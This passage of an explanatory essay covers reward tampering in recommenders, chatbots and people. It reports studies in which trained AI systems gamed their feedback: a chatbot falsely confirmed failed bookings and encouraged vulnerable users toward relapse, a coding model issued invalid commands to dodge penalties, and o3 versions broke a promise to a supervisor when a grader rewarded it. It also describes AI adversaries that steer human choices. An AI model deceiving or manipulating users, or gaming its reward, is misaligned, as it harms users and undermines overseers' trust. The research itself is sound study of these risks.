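Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks from the strong-left user by showing her right-wing articles first. If $p$ is always 1.1 (an invented value) and she sees only left-wing articles, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Starting with seven right-wing articles brings in only 0.7 expected clicks from those seven, but it raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the ceiling of 0.75. The other 23 recommendations then bring in 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

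The trained recommender learned this kind of strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated it over 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode working out their leanings, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same stages with users who had not appeared in training. With the centrist, it mostly recommended what the centrist already liked.

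Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a recommender exploits user tampering by asking whether it would have learned to recommend something different if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The centrist is effectively in that situation, which is why it matters that the recommender treated the centrist differently.

As evidence about real people, the simulation is weak. Its authors based the polarization rule on studies of social media users who became more polarized after seeing opposing views, but they describe their version as greatly simplified, and they wrote it in by hand. What they did show is that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover such an effect, if one exists, without being told to look for it. The strategy was also less profitable than one might expect. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned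 similar totals. (By chance, it would have shown about three opposing articles along the way, so it polarized users a little too.)

Again, the users did not learn from reward. The simulation gave them none, and a right-wing article changed a left-wing user whether or not she clicked on it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can write anything, while the recommenders in these simulations choose only among a few kinds of article, so training a chatbot can find far more ways to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations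 with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage the user, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
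| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after trying it, which raised later ratings | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards trying it |
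| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and then grew more extreme. Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one small model.

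Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, but only some of it requires the chatbot to change the user. In the therapy and political settings, the simulated users approved of encouragement and agreement from the start, and the chatbot learned to provide both. It would have learned the same answers even if its messages could not affect users' preferences, so Kasirzadeh and Evans would not count this as user tampering. It is closer to reward gaming, except that the flaw is in the user's judgment rather than in a written reward function.

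The lie about the booking, by contrast, earns a good rating only because the user believes she has a ticket. The chatbot has corrupted the information she uses to judge it, which is input tampering with a person as the sensor. In the advice setting, the chatbot's reward depends on what it persuades the user to do, because her experience of doing it affects her later ratings. That also fits the tampered-source reading, but Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic because it assumes that a harmful choice turns out pleasantly.

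Not all users in distress reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. The chatbot saw background on each user, suggesting either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made independent decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background did not describe them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

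This result makes the realism of the simulated raters less important. The finding requires only that a few people would thank a therapist for encouraging a relapse, even if most would not, and that the chatbot has some way to recognize them. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour hard to catch with average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users looked no different from the original.

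The countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each training cycle. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never discover that the chatbot discouraged them because its tool was broken, whereas they would discover a false booking at the airport at the latest.

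None of these results depends on the user learning anything. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and each simulated user started afresh, so no habit could form. A real person might learn from a pleasant experience in the advice setting, but in the simulation that experience only raised the user's next ratings. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. The effect of better long-horizon training is therefore still unknown.

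Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because that would be hard to do ethically in settings like these. They point to a user study that Wen and colleagues published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study covered factual and coding questions, where much less was at stake.

### Ratings from real users

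The best-known case with real users was an accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but still considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

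Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI trusted the trial. Approval was a poor guide in that decision, as it had been in training.

The evidence does not establish that the chatbot manipulated its users for better ratings, though the episode is often described that way. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also did not report that the model had changed what users believed or preferred. Many users may simply have liked being agreed with, as the simulated users in the therapy setting did, and rated the answers accordingly. Anyone who changed their plans because of ChatGPT's praise was influenced,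 but it is unclear whether that kind of influence raised the ratings on which OpenAI trained. OpenAI's explanation also does not depend on users having learned a habit.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people later regret. But it could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies people, since the polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation increased the recommender's reward only because that reward included later clicks.

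*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test by Meta, which used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from its Meta AI chatbot. People do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. They then used its predictions, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a much larger Llama model. They randomly assigned users to versions that gave hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

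The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. If the starting rate was about one in a thousand, the larger increase was from 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to roughly 13. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Both versions scored somewhat lower on helpfulness and safety in the researchers' offline scoring, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more.

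Users were randomly assigned to versions, so the training must have caused the additional hearts. This is stronger evidence about real people than anything in the GPT-4o episode, but it covers only their reactions. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' moods, beliefs or tastes had changed. People may have given more hearts because they already liked cheerful answers.

When Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model had probably learned to exploit this custom. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction, but a heart sent in reply to a goodbye is weak evidence that the user liked the answer before it. The observed reward rose above the intended one, and this didn't require any change in users' standards.

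The model also never learned from live reactions during training. Its reward came from predicted hearts, which resembles the earlier proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks so that it cannot gain by changing the user. The model still exploited the proxy, so preventing a system from tampering with people would not solve that problem.

Engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, train on users' real reactions much more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they release a version of their Composer model, turn users' responses into rewards, and release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

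Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Both tricks exploited the rules that turned users' behaviour into a score and did not require changing what users wanted or believed. The engineers fixed them by changing those rules.

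Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when a model stops helping. That is plausible for failures that annoy users, such as broken commands, which training on their reactions will tend to expose. The argument is weaker for the false booking, which pleases the user because she doesn't notice it is false, and for a gradual change in her taste, after which she may have no complaint.

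Users of Meta AI and Composer may well have learned things during these tests, such as how to phrase a request. Neither company measured this, and the reported results do not depend on it.

### Does the system pursue its reward?

Saying that the booking chatbot lied "to get a good rating" can mean that it represented the rating and chose the lie as a way to obtain it. It can also mean only that earlier lies received good ratings and training made similar answers more likely. The AI researcher Alex Turner defended the second interpretation in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that, in common training methods, reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal.

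Whether a system pursues reward depends partly on its algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender chooses its recommendations by estimating future clicks, so it pursues reward in a thin sense. The agents in Krueger and colleagues' game did not estimate their future rewards, but the selection process still filled the population with agents that gave up present reward for future reward. Language models are harder to classify because nobody programs them to predict reward when they answer, but they may learn to do so.

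When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, Williams and colleagues' chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and rarely stated a harmful motive. This gives some support to Turner's picture, but the evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to settle the question by experiment. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model with good habits can behave identically as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, but they should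 behave differently when their beliefs about the grader change.

The researchers changed those beliefs by further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. They made two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain style of code, $f$, while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that hears only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and adopt the style to please them. The measure is

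$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each rate is how often a copy writes code in style $f$, $G$ is the grader's supposed preference and $D$ is that of the opposing party. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Besides users, the opposing parties included OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

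Højmark and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The pattern was clearer when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

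Before reading any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise at a rate close to this 87%. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour most, so much of its honesty seems to have depended on the prospect of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account, gives a simpler example of the same tendency. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

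To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its average grader gap on one style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. The method was less reliable with a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

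Pursuit of reward may also be a matter of degree. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that supplied the two cheating models, places reward-seeking in a broader family of motives and argues that the others are about as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as often taking unintended actions to score well, but still somewhat incoherently.

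The tampered-source reading requires only that influence on a person raised the reward and that the system behaves as it does because of this. The system does not have to pursue reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans make their comparison with a world in which recommendations change nobody, without referring to what the recommender represents or wants. A chatbot that told the booking lie by reflex would still have learned it because the lie misled the people rating the chatbot.

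Pursuing reward is also different from tampering with its source. The o3 versions adjusted their behaviour to a grader without altering it. They deceived a supervisor, but the supervisor did not supply their reward, and the grader in the documents was an automated program. The result did not require any person in the experiment to learn or change.

Whether a chatbot pursues approval or just has a habit of flattering users matters for predicting what it will do next. If a company stopped using thumbs-up ratings, a chatbot with the habit would probably go on flattering users until further training removed the habit. A chatbot that pursued approval might stop as soon as it learned of the change, and while the ratings still counted, it might look for ways to influence users that it had never tried in training. Højmark and colleagues' method could in principle distinguish the two, but it would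 need adapting, because in a product trained on ratings the user is also the grader. The invented documents would have to separate what users reward from what they want, for instance by reporting that people press thumbs-up for praise but would rather hear about the flaw in their business plan.

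## How a product can train the person who uses it

Only the AI systems had to learn in those experiments, whereas the trained-learner reading explains a person's behavior by the person's own learning. Psychologists describe that learning with much the same equations that engineers use for feeds, so researchers can calculate how a pattern of rewards should affect a person and compare that with what people actually do.

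### Learning from surprise

Suppose a woman installs an app and starts checking it for messages and funny clips. Let $V$ be the reward she expects from a check and $r$ the reward she gets, which is 1 if she finds something she enjoys and 0 if she doesn't. The difference, $r - V$, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when a check turns out better than she expected and negative when it turns out worse. After each check, she corrects her expectation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

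$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

The fraction $\alpha$, called the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2 and she starts out expecting nothing, her first enjoyable check produces an error of 1 and raises $V$ to 0.2. A second produces an error of 0.8 and raises $V$ to 0.36, and a third raises it to 0.488. She learns less from each reward than from the one before because she increasingly expects it.

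The higher $V$ is, the more likely she is to check again. She doesn't have to calculate anything or notice that her expectation has changed. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) note in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* that the brain probably signals these errors through the chemical messenger dopamine.

### Ten checks with rewards and ten without

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which actions bring a reward, and when. People who worry about apps often say that intermittent schedules, in which checking the app only sometimes brings a reward, are the most gripping. We can use the update rule to test that claim.

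Suppose the woman makes ten checks only because the app is new. On one schedule, every check brings a reward, and $V$ ends at $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 0.893. On the other, half the checks bring a reward, and the final value depends on the order. If rewards and misses alternate, $V$ ends at 0.397 when the last check is a miss and at 0.496 when it is a reward. The average over all possible orders is 0.446. After the ten checks, the app stops giving rewards, and each further check multiplies $V$ by 0.8.

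| Checks without a reward | $V$ if every earlier check paid off | $V$ if half of them did (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.893 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.183 |
| 7 | 0.187 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.048 |

Suppose checking takes a little effort, so she gives up once $V$ falls below 0.2. She then gives up after four empty checks on the half-rewarded schedule and after seven on the other, because $V$ shrinks by a fifth with each empty check on both schedules but starts half as high on the half-rewarded one.

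In laboratory studies, animals and people usually keep responding for longer after rewards stop if they had previously been rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, and most comparisons between feeds and slot machines rely on it. The simplest learning rule predicts the opposite, because a reward always leaves the learned value $V$ higher than a miss would have. Changing the learning rate, or using separate rates for good and bad surprises, doesn't fix this. Intermittent rewards may still keep people using a product, but some further mechanism is needed to explain why.

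One possible explanation is that people try to work out whether the rewards have stopped. Suppose the woman starts out thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have. If every check used to bring a reward, a single miss confirms it. If half of them did, a miss is twice as likely when the rewards have stopped as when they haven't, so each miss doubles the odds that they have stopped. Those odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after six misses and pass even at the seventh. If she quits once she thinks the rewards have probably stopped, she will check for longer after the half-rewarded schedule, which matches the laboratory results.

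Another possible explanation is habit, meaning behaviour that people repeat because they have repeated it before. Ten checks build the same amount of habit whether or not they turn up a good clip. But someone who wants five good clips needs only five checks if every check turns one up, and about ten if only half do, so she gets about twice the practice in the second case. Turner and colleagues suggest that intermittent rewards and infinite scroll may make people rely more on habit, though their study does not test this.

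### How often to act

A person also has to decide how often to check or post. Acting quickly takes effort. Waiting has a cost too, because she could have been collecting rewards in the meantime, and that cost is higher when rewards have been plentiful. Earlier researchers had worked out this trade-off for animals pressing levers. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, applied it to people who post pictures and receive likes. In their model, the prediction error after a post is

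$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where $R$ is the number of likes, $\tau$ is the time since the person's previous post, $C$ is how much she minds the effort, and $\bar{R}$ is her running estimate of the average reward rate, which she updates after every post. The middle term penalizes posting in quick succession and the last term penalizes waiting. If the number of likes doesn't depend on the wait, the two costs together are smallest when

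$$\tau = \sqrt{C / \bar{R}}$$

In an invented example with $C$ = 8 and an average reward rate of 2, the best wait is 2 days. If the reward rate rises to 8, the best wait falls to 1 day. The person in the model adjusts her wait by trial and error instead of solving this equation. Her waits vary by chance, and if she waits longer than the last time and the result is disappointing, she shortens the next wait.

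Schedules differ in what triggers a reward. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of actions, as when roughly one swipe in five brings up a good clip. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time and the next action collects it, which is closer to checking for replies. Someone who swipes twice as much will find about twice as many good clips, but checking twice as often for a friend's reply won't make the friend write sooner. Lindström and colleagues explain that the theory predicts people will act faster on either kind of schedule when the average reward is higher.

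### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström and colleagues tested that prediction on more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. Roughly half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where fewer people post for money.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. When a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low, the wait before the next post was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter. Users fell into four groups based on the model's parameters, and the steady-rate model did better for one group, so likes do not drive everyone's posting.

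These results could arise without any learning. A gardener may post more often in June and have better flowers to show, so her likes and posts would rise together. Lindström and colleagues found that past likes improved their predictions of when somebody would post, even after accounting for the timing of that person's earlier posts. That deals with part of the problem, but it can't rule out the effects of everything that changes over a season.

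Their experiment deals with this problem better. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted on a website built to resemble social media. The likes they received appeared to come from other participants, but a program drew the numbers at random, from 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. The order of the halves varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

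Because the program set the likes, the difference in likes must have caused the difference in speed. But the effect was small. Participants posted about once every two minutes, and more than tripling the average number of likes changed that interval by only about 13 seconds. No condition removed likes altogether, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would have kept posting without them.

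### Where habit comes in

Turner and colleagues asked how much of people's posting follows rewards and how much is repetition. They studied 2,696 Twitter users who had filled in wellbeing questionnaires on a University of Pennsylvania website and shared their account names. They explored the data from 1,138 users, publicly registered their analysis plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558.

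Their model has a reward part and a habit part. The reward part estimates the likes that the next post will bring, $\hat{R}$, with the same update rule as in the app example, and sets the wait at $C/\hat{R}$, so somebody who expects twice as many likes waits half as long. The habit part ignores likes. It keeps a running average $H$ of the person's recent waits,

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha_A (\tau - H)$$

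and repeats that average. The person's typical wait then combines the two:

$$\text{wait} = \omega_H H + (1 - \omega_H)\,\frac{C}{\hat{R}}$$

The habit weight, $\omega_H$, is between 0 and 1. Suppose somebody has been posting every two days, and her likes then fall by half, so the reward part alone would give a wait of four days. With a habit weight of 0.25, she will wait 3.5 days on average. With a habit weight of 0.75, she will wait 2.5 days, which is close to her old interval.

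Turner and colleagues compared seven models, including pure habit, pure reward learning and a steady posting rate. Models that combined reward learning and habit fitted best in both samples, and also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Habit may help to explain the modest effect in the meme experiment, since someone who followed the reward part alone would have cut her wait by more than two-thirds when her likes tripled. The experiment's 25 minutes may also have been too short for participants to finish learning.

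The reward part was still necessary. Users tended to post again sooner after a post received more likes than their previous ten had averaged, and simulated users without a reward part did not. But the tendency was weak, and many other things affect when people post.

More frequent posters relied more on habit. They had higher habit weights, and their waits between posts followed a longer stretch of their own past behaviour. In a version of the model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, they also reacted less when a post received fewer likes than they expected. These associations were again modest, with differences in habit weight accounting for only about 1% of the variation in posting frequency. It is also unclear which comes first, since frequent posting could build a habit or result from one. "Habit" here means only that a person's posting rhythm persists regardless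 of likes, so a press officer who schedules a tweet every morning would also look habitual.

Younger users and women relied somewhat more on reward learning, while older users and men relied more on habit. The model's parameters had no detectable relation to wellbeing. The first sample showed signs of a curved relation, with wellbeing changing direction as habit weight increased, but the second did not. Turner and colleagues caution that their study may have lacked the statistical power to find a relation. Their questionnaire also tracks happiness more closely than distress.

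Evidence that likes have trained someone does not show that the training has hurt her, and the amount of harm has to be measured separately. The study found no relation to wellbeing, but this does not rule out harm, because the study compared people with one another and did not follow any of them as their use became more habitual.

### Steering people on purpose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built AI systems to steer people toward particular choices, which nobody in those field studies was trying to do. In their main experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program called the adversary sets whether each square would pay. It is designed to make the person prefer one of the squares, called the target.

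Over 100 choices, the adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't assign rewards only to the target. But the person receives a reward only if they choose the square it is assigned to, and the adversary can exploit that.

Training such a system directly on people would take far too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 earlier participants. They then trained the adversary by reinforcement learning against this simulated person, giving it a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time on average.

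*AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli and Nock worked, describes this result as success "about 70% of the time". That figure is the average share of choices that went to the option the system was steering people toward, not the share of people it captured. A person with no preference would choose that option 50% of the time.

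In simulations, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target steadily. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally and assigned rewards to the other square, where the person would not see them. If the person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. It arrived at intermittent rewards because they kept the person choosing the target almost as well as constant ones and left more rewards for later.

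Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learner, a program that learns by essentially the same update rule as the woman with the app. It steered 73.4% of the Q-learner's choices but only 58.1% of those made by the network that imitated people. The adversary trained against that network steered only 55.2% of the Q-learner's choices. People evidently don't learn from rewards quite as the simple rule describes, so a system built to steer them works much better with a more accurate model of how they learn.

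Dezfouli and colleagues tried two other tasks. In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common symbol and don't press it when they see a rare one. In the trust game, a person receives 20 units of money each round and can send some to a partner, played here by the adversary. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the adversary decides how much to return.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
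|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, 100 choices | When each square would pay | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go, 350 symbols | The order of the symbols | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 by people who saw a random order |
| Trust game, 10 rounds, adversary out for profit | How much it returned | 209 | It earned more than a partner that returned random amounts |
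| Trust game, 10 rounds, adversary out for equal earnings | How much it returned | 155 | The earnings of the two sides ended up closer together |

The go/no-go result is not evidence of training by reward, because the adversary changed only what people saw. The trust game is harder to classify. The profit-seeking adversary returned a lot of money early on, then less, and nothing in the last round. The generous early returns may have reinforced sending money, but they may also have persuaded people that their partner was honest, which people can believe without forming a habit.

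The task with the squares contains both loops from the original comparison between a feed and its viewer. The person learns from smiley faces, and the adversary learned during its training from the choices of a simulated person. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms, the adversary engaged in transition tampering by training the person. This was not reward tampering, because Dezfouli and colleagues wanted the target choices themselves.

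*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the squares and go/no-go tasks to examine what changes in a person whom such an adversary steers. The researchers fitted networks with only four internal units, few enough to inspect, to people's choices. For each kind of event, such as choosing one of the squares and getting nothing, they calculated a fixed point, the level of preference at which the network would settle if that event kept happening. For unrewarded choices of one square, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are the log-odds of choosing the same square again, the probability rises from 44% to 75%.

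In the same task, George and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to rewarded choices. The adversary seems to have worked mainly by changing what people did after a miss. Under the simple update rule, a long run of misses drives the expected reward to zero, but the steered people apparently came to disregard misses, much as animals do after partial reinforcement.

This interpretation calls for caution because the adversary tends to withhold rewards from the target when the person already favours it. Misses and loyalty will therefore occur together in the data even if the misses did not produce the loyalty. A very small network might not separate the two.

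People varied a good deal in how easily they were steered. George and colleagues report that 36% resisted, and that these people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. A person's fixed point in ordinary play predicted how far the adversary would move them (correlation −0.60). The researchers propose auditing reward schedules by looking for such shifts in users' behaviour.

### A trainer that learns nothing

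A program can train people without learning from their choices, although an adversary that does learn from them resembles a modern feed. The program in the meme experiment drew the number of likes at random from two fixed ranges. It had no objective and recorded no reward of its own, yet it changed how fast people posted.

A fixed schedule can also steer people towards a particular choice. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the task with 25 rewards for each option, considered schedules that a designer writes in full before play begins. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ of them. In simulations with a Q-learner, a schedule optimized for that learner produced 64% target choices, one based on a designer's intuition produced 55%, and one optimized for the wrong model of the learner produced 53%. The schedule can be a printed list because the designer can apply all the knowledge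 of how the learner works when writing it.

A later competition used the same task with 3,521 human participants. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most effective entry, a set of hand-written rules that reacted to each person's choices but did not learn. As long as a person kept choosing the target, rewards arrived in a recognizable pattern, with gaps that gradually lengthened. If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues had reached with a neural network. One reward schedule fixed in advance did only about five percentage points worse.

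These rewards were intermittent but deliberately predictable, which fits poorly with the popular idea that unpredictability hooks people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people find regular patterns rewarding in themselves, and that models based on reward alone may be incomplete. Ordinary reward learning could still explain part of the effect, because people who rarely tried the other option found few of its rewards, so in their experience it was less rewarding.

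The steering also cost participants money. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who organized the competition, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour more effectively than qualitative psychological principles. This is hard to reconcile with the success of a program built on a hunch about patterns, unless the two findings come from different parts of the competition, which had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for programs that react to the participant. Either way, the schedule's designer could finish learning before the first participant began.

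Suppose a small game studio copies a daily login bonus from a rival's app and never looks at its own usage data. The bonus may well teach players to open the game every morning. But the studio uses no engagement metric and no algorithm that maximizes one, so there is no reward to tamper with.

### From likes to scrolling

It is less clear that platforms train their users through likes, because likes come from other people. But a platform can influence how many likes a post gets by choosing how many people see it. If one viewer in fifty likes a picture, showing it to 1,000 people instead of 500 raises its likes from about ten to about twenty. The platform also decides whether to display the like count and when to notify the user of new likes.

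Neither field study establishes that a platform used this influence to shape anyone's posting. When the Instagram users in Lindström and colleagues' study entered their contest, Instagram still showed posts in chronological order. Those users were learning from their audience's use of a like button that the site provided. Ranking algorithms also complicate the analysis of later data. Turner and colleagues assume in their model that likes don't depend on how often a person posts, but they point out that frequent posting may raise a user's visibility. She might then post more because she has correctly learned that it brings her more likes.

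Posting is also very different from scrolling. The Twitter users posted about once every two days, and each post took some effort and earned a number that researchers can look up. The viewer in the first section, whose feed filled up with restored knives, may never post anything. She swipes every few seconds, and her reward is amusement or relief from boredom, which no platform records directly. Turner and colleagues say their model could be extended to scrolling, but leave this to future work. So the best field evidence of reward learning concerns rewards that a platform controls only indirectly, and there is much less evidence about the clips themselves, which the feed chooses one by one.

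The laboratory tasks resemble scrolling in their pace, but their participants had agreed to make a set number of choices between two options, and nobody could earn more by leaving. Shifting someone's choice from one option to the other is probably easier than keeping a train passenger on her phone when she could look out of the window.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) tried to apply this kind of learning to recommenders in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. In one of their models, a user's tastes move towards content that was better than she expected and away from content that was worse. They acknowledge that the evidence for this effect transfers less easily to recommenders than the evidence for other effects they modelled. Much of it comes from animals, and the closest human studies concern things like shoppers' responses to delivery costs. The evidence is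 also about behaviour, so applying it to preferences requires an extra assumption.

Curmei and colleagues also model mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often, even without any reward. In one experiment they cite, people rated the shapes of fictitious products about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional time they saw them. After two months of restorations, the viewer may watch them to the end because she has usually enjoyed them or because she has grown used to them. The feed would record the same number of seconds in either case.

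## When training a person amounts to wireheading

Teachers and employers also train people with rewards, but we don't normally call that wireheading, because wireheading requires a separation between a reward and the outcome it is supposed to track. When a piano teacher praises a pupil for playing a clean scale, the pupil practises more, and her pleasure in the praise depends on how well she played. If the teacher praised every scale, the pupil might enjoy her lessons just as much and attend just as often, but her pleasure would no longer depend on her playing.

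Separation is not enough, though. Doughnuts please people partly because a taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce. The pleasure may now be a poor guide to what is good for them, but the baker has not altered their taste, and the sugar is real. Everitt and colleagues would call the equivalent in an AI system reward gaming, because it exploits a flawed reward function without touching it. By the same reasoning, a product induces wireheading in a person only if it meets three conditions:

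- Her behaviour changes because she learns from rewards that the product controls.
- Those rewards arrive without the outcome that they are supposed to track.
- This happens because the product interferes with the process that produces the rewards, by changing how she responds or by giving her false information, and not merely because that process was already a poor guide.

The experiments with likes, memes and smiley faces provide evidence only about the first condition.

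### What a person's reward is supposed to track

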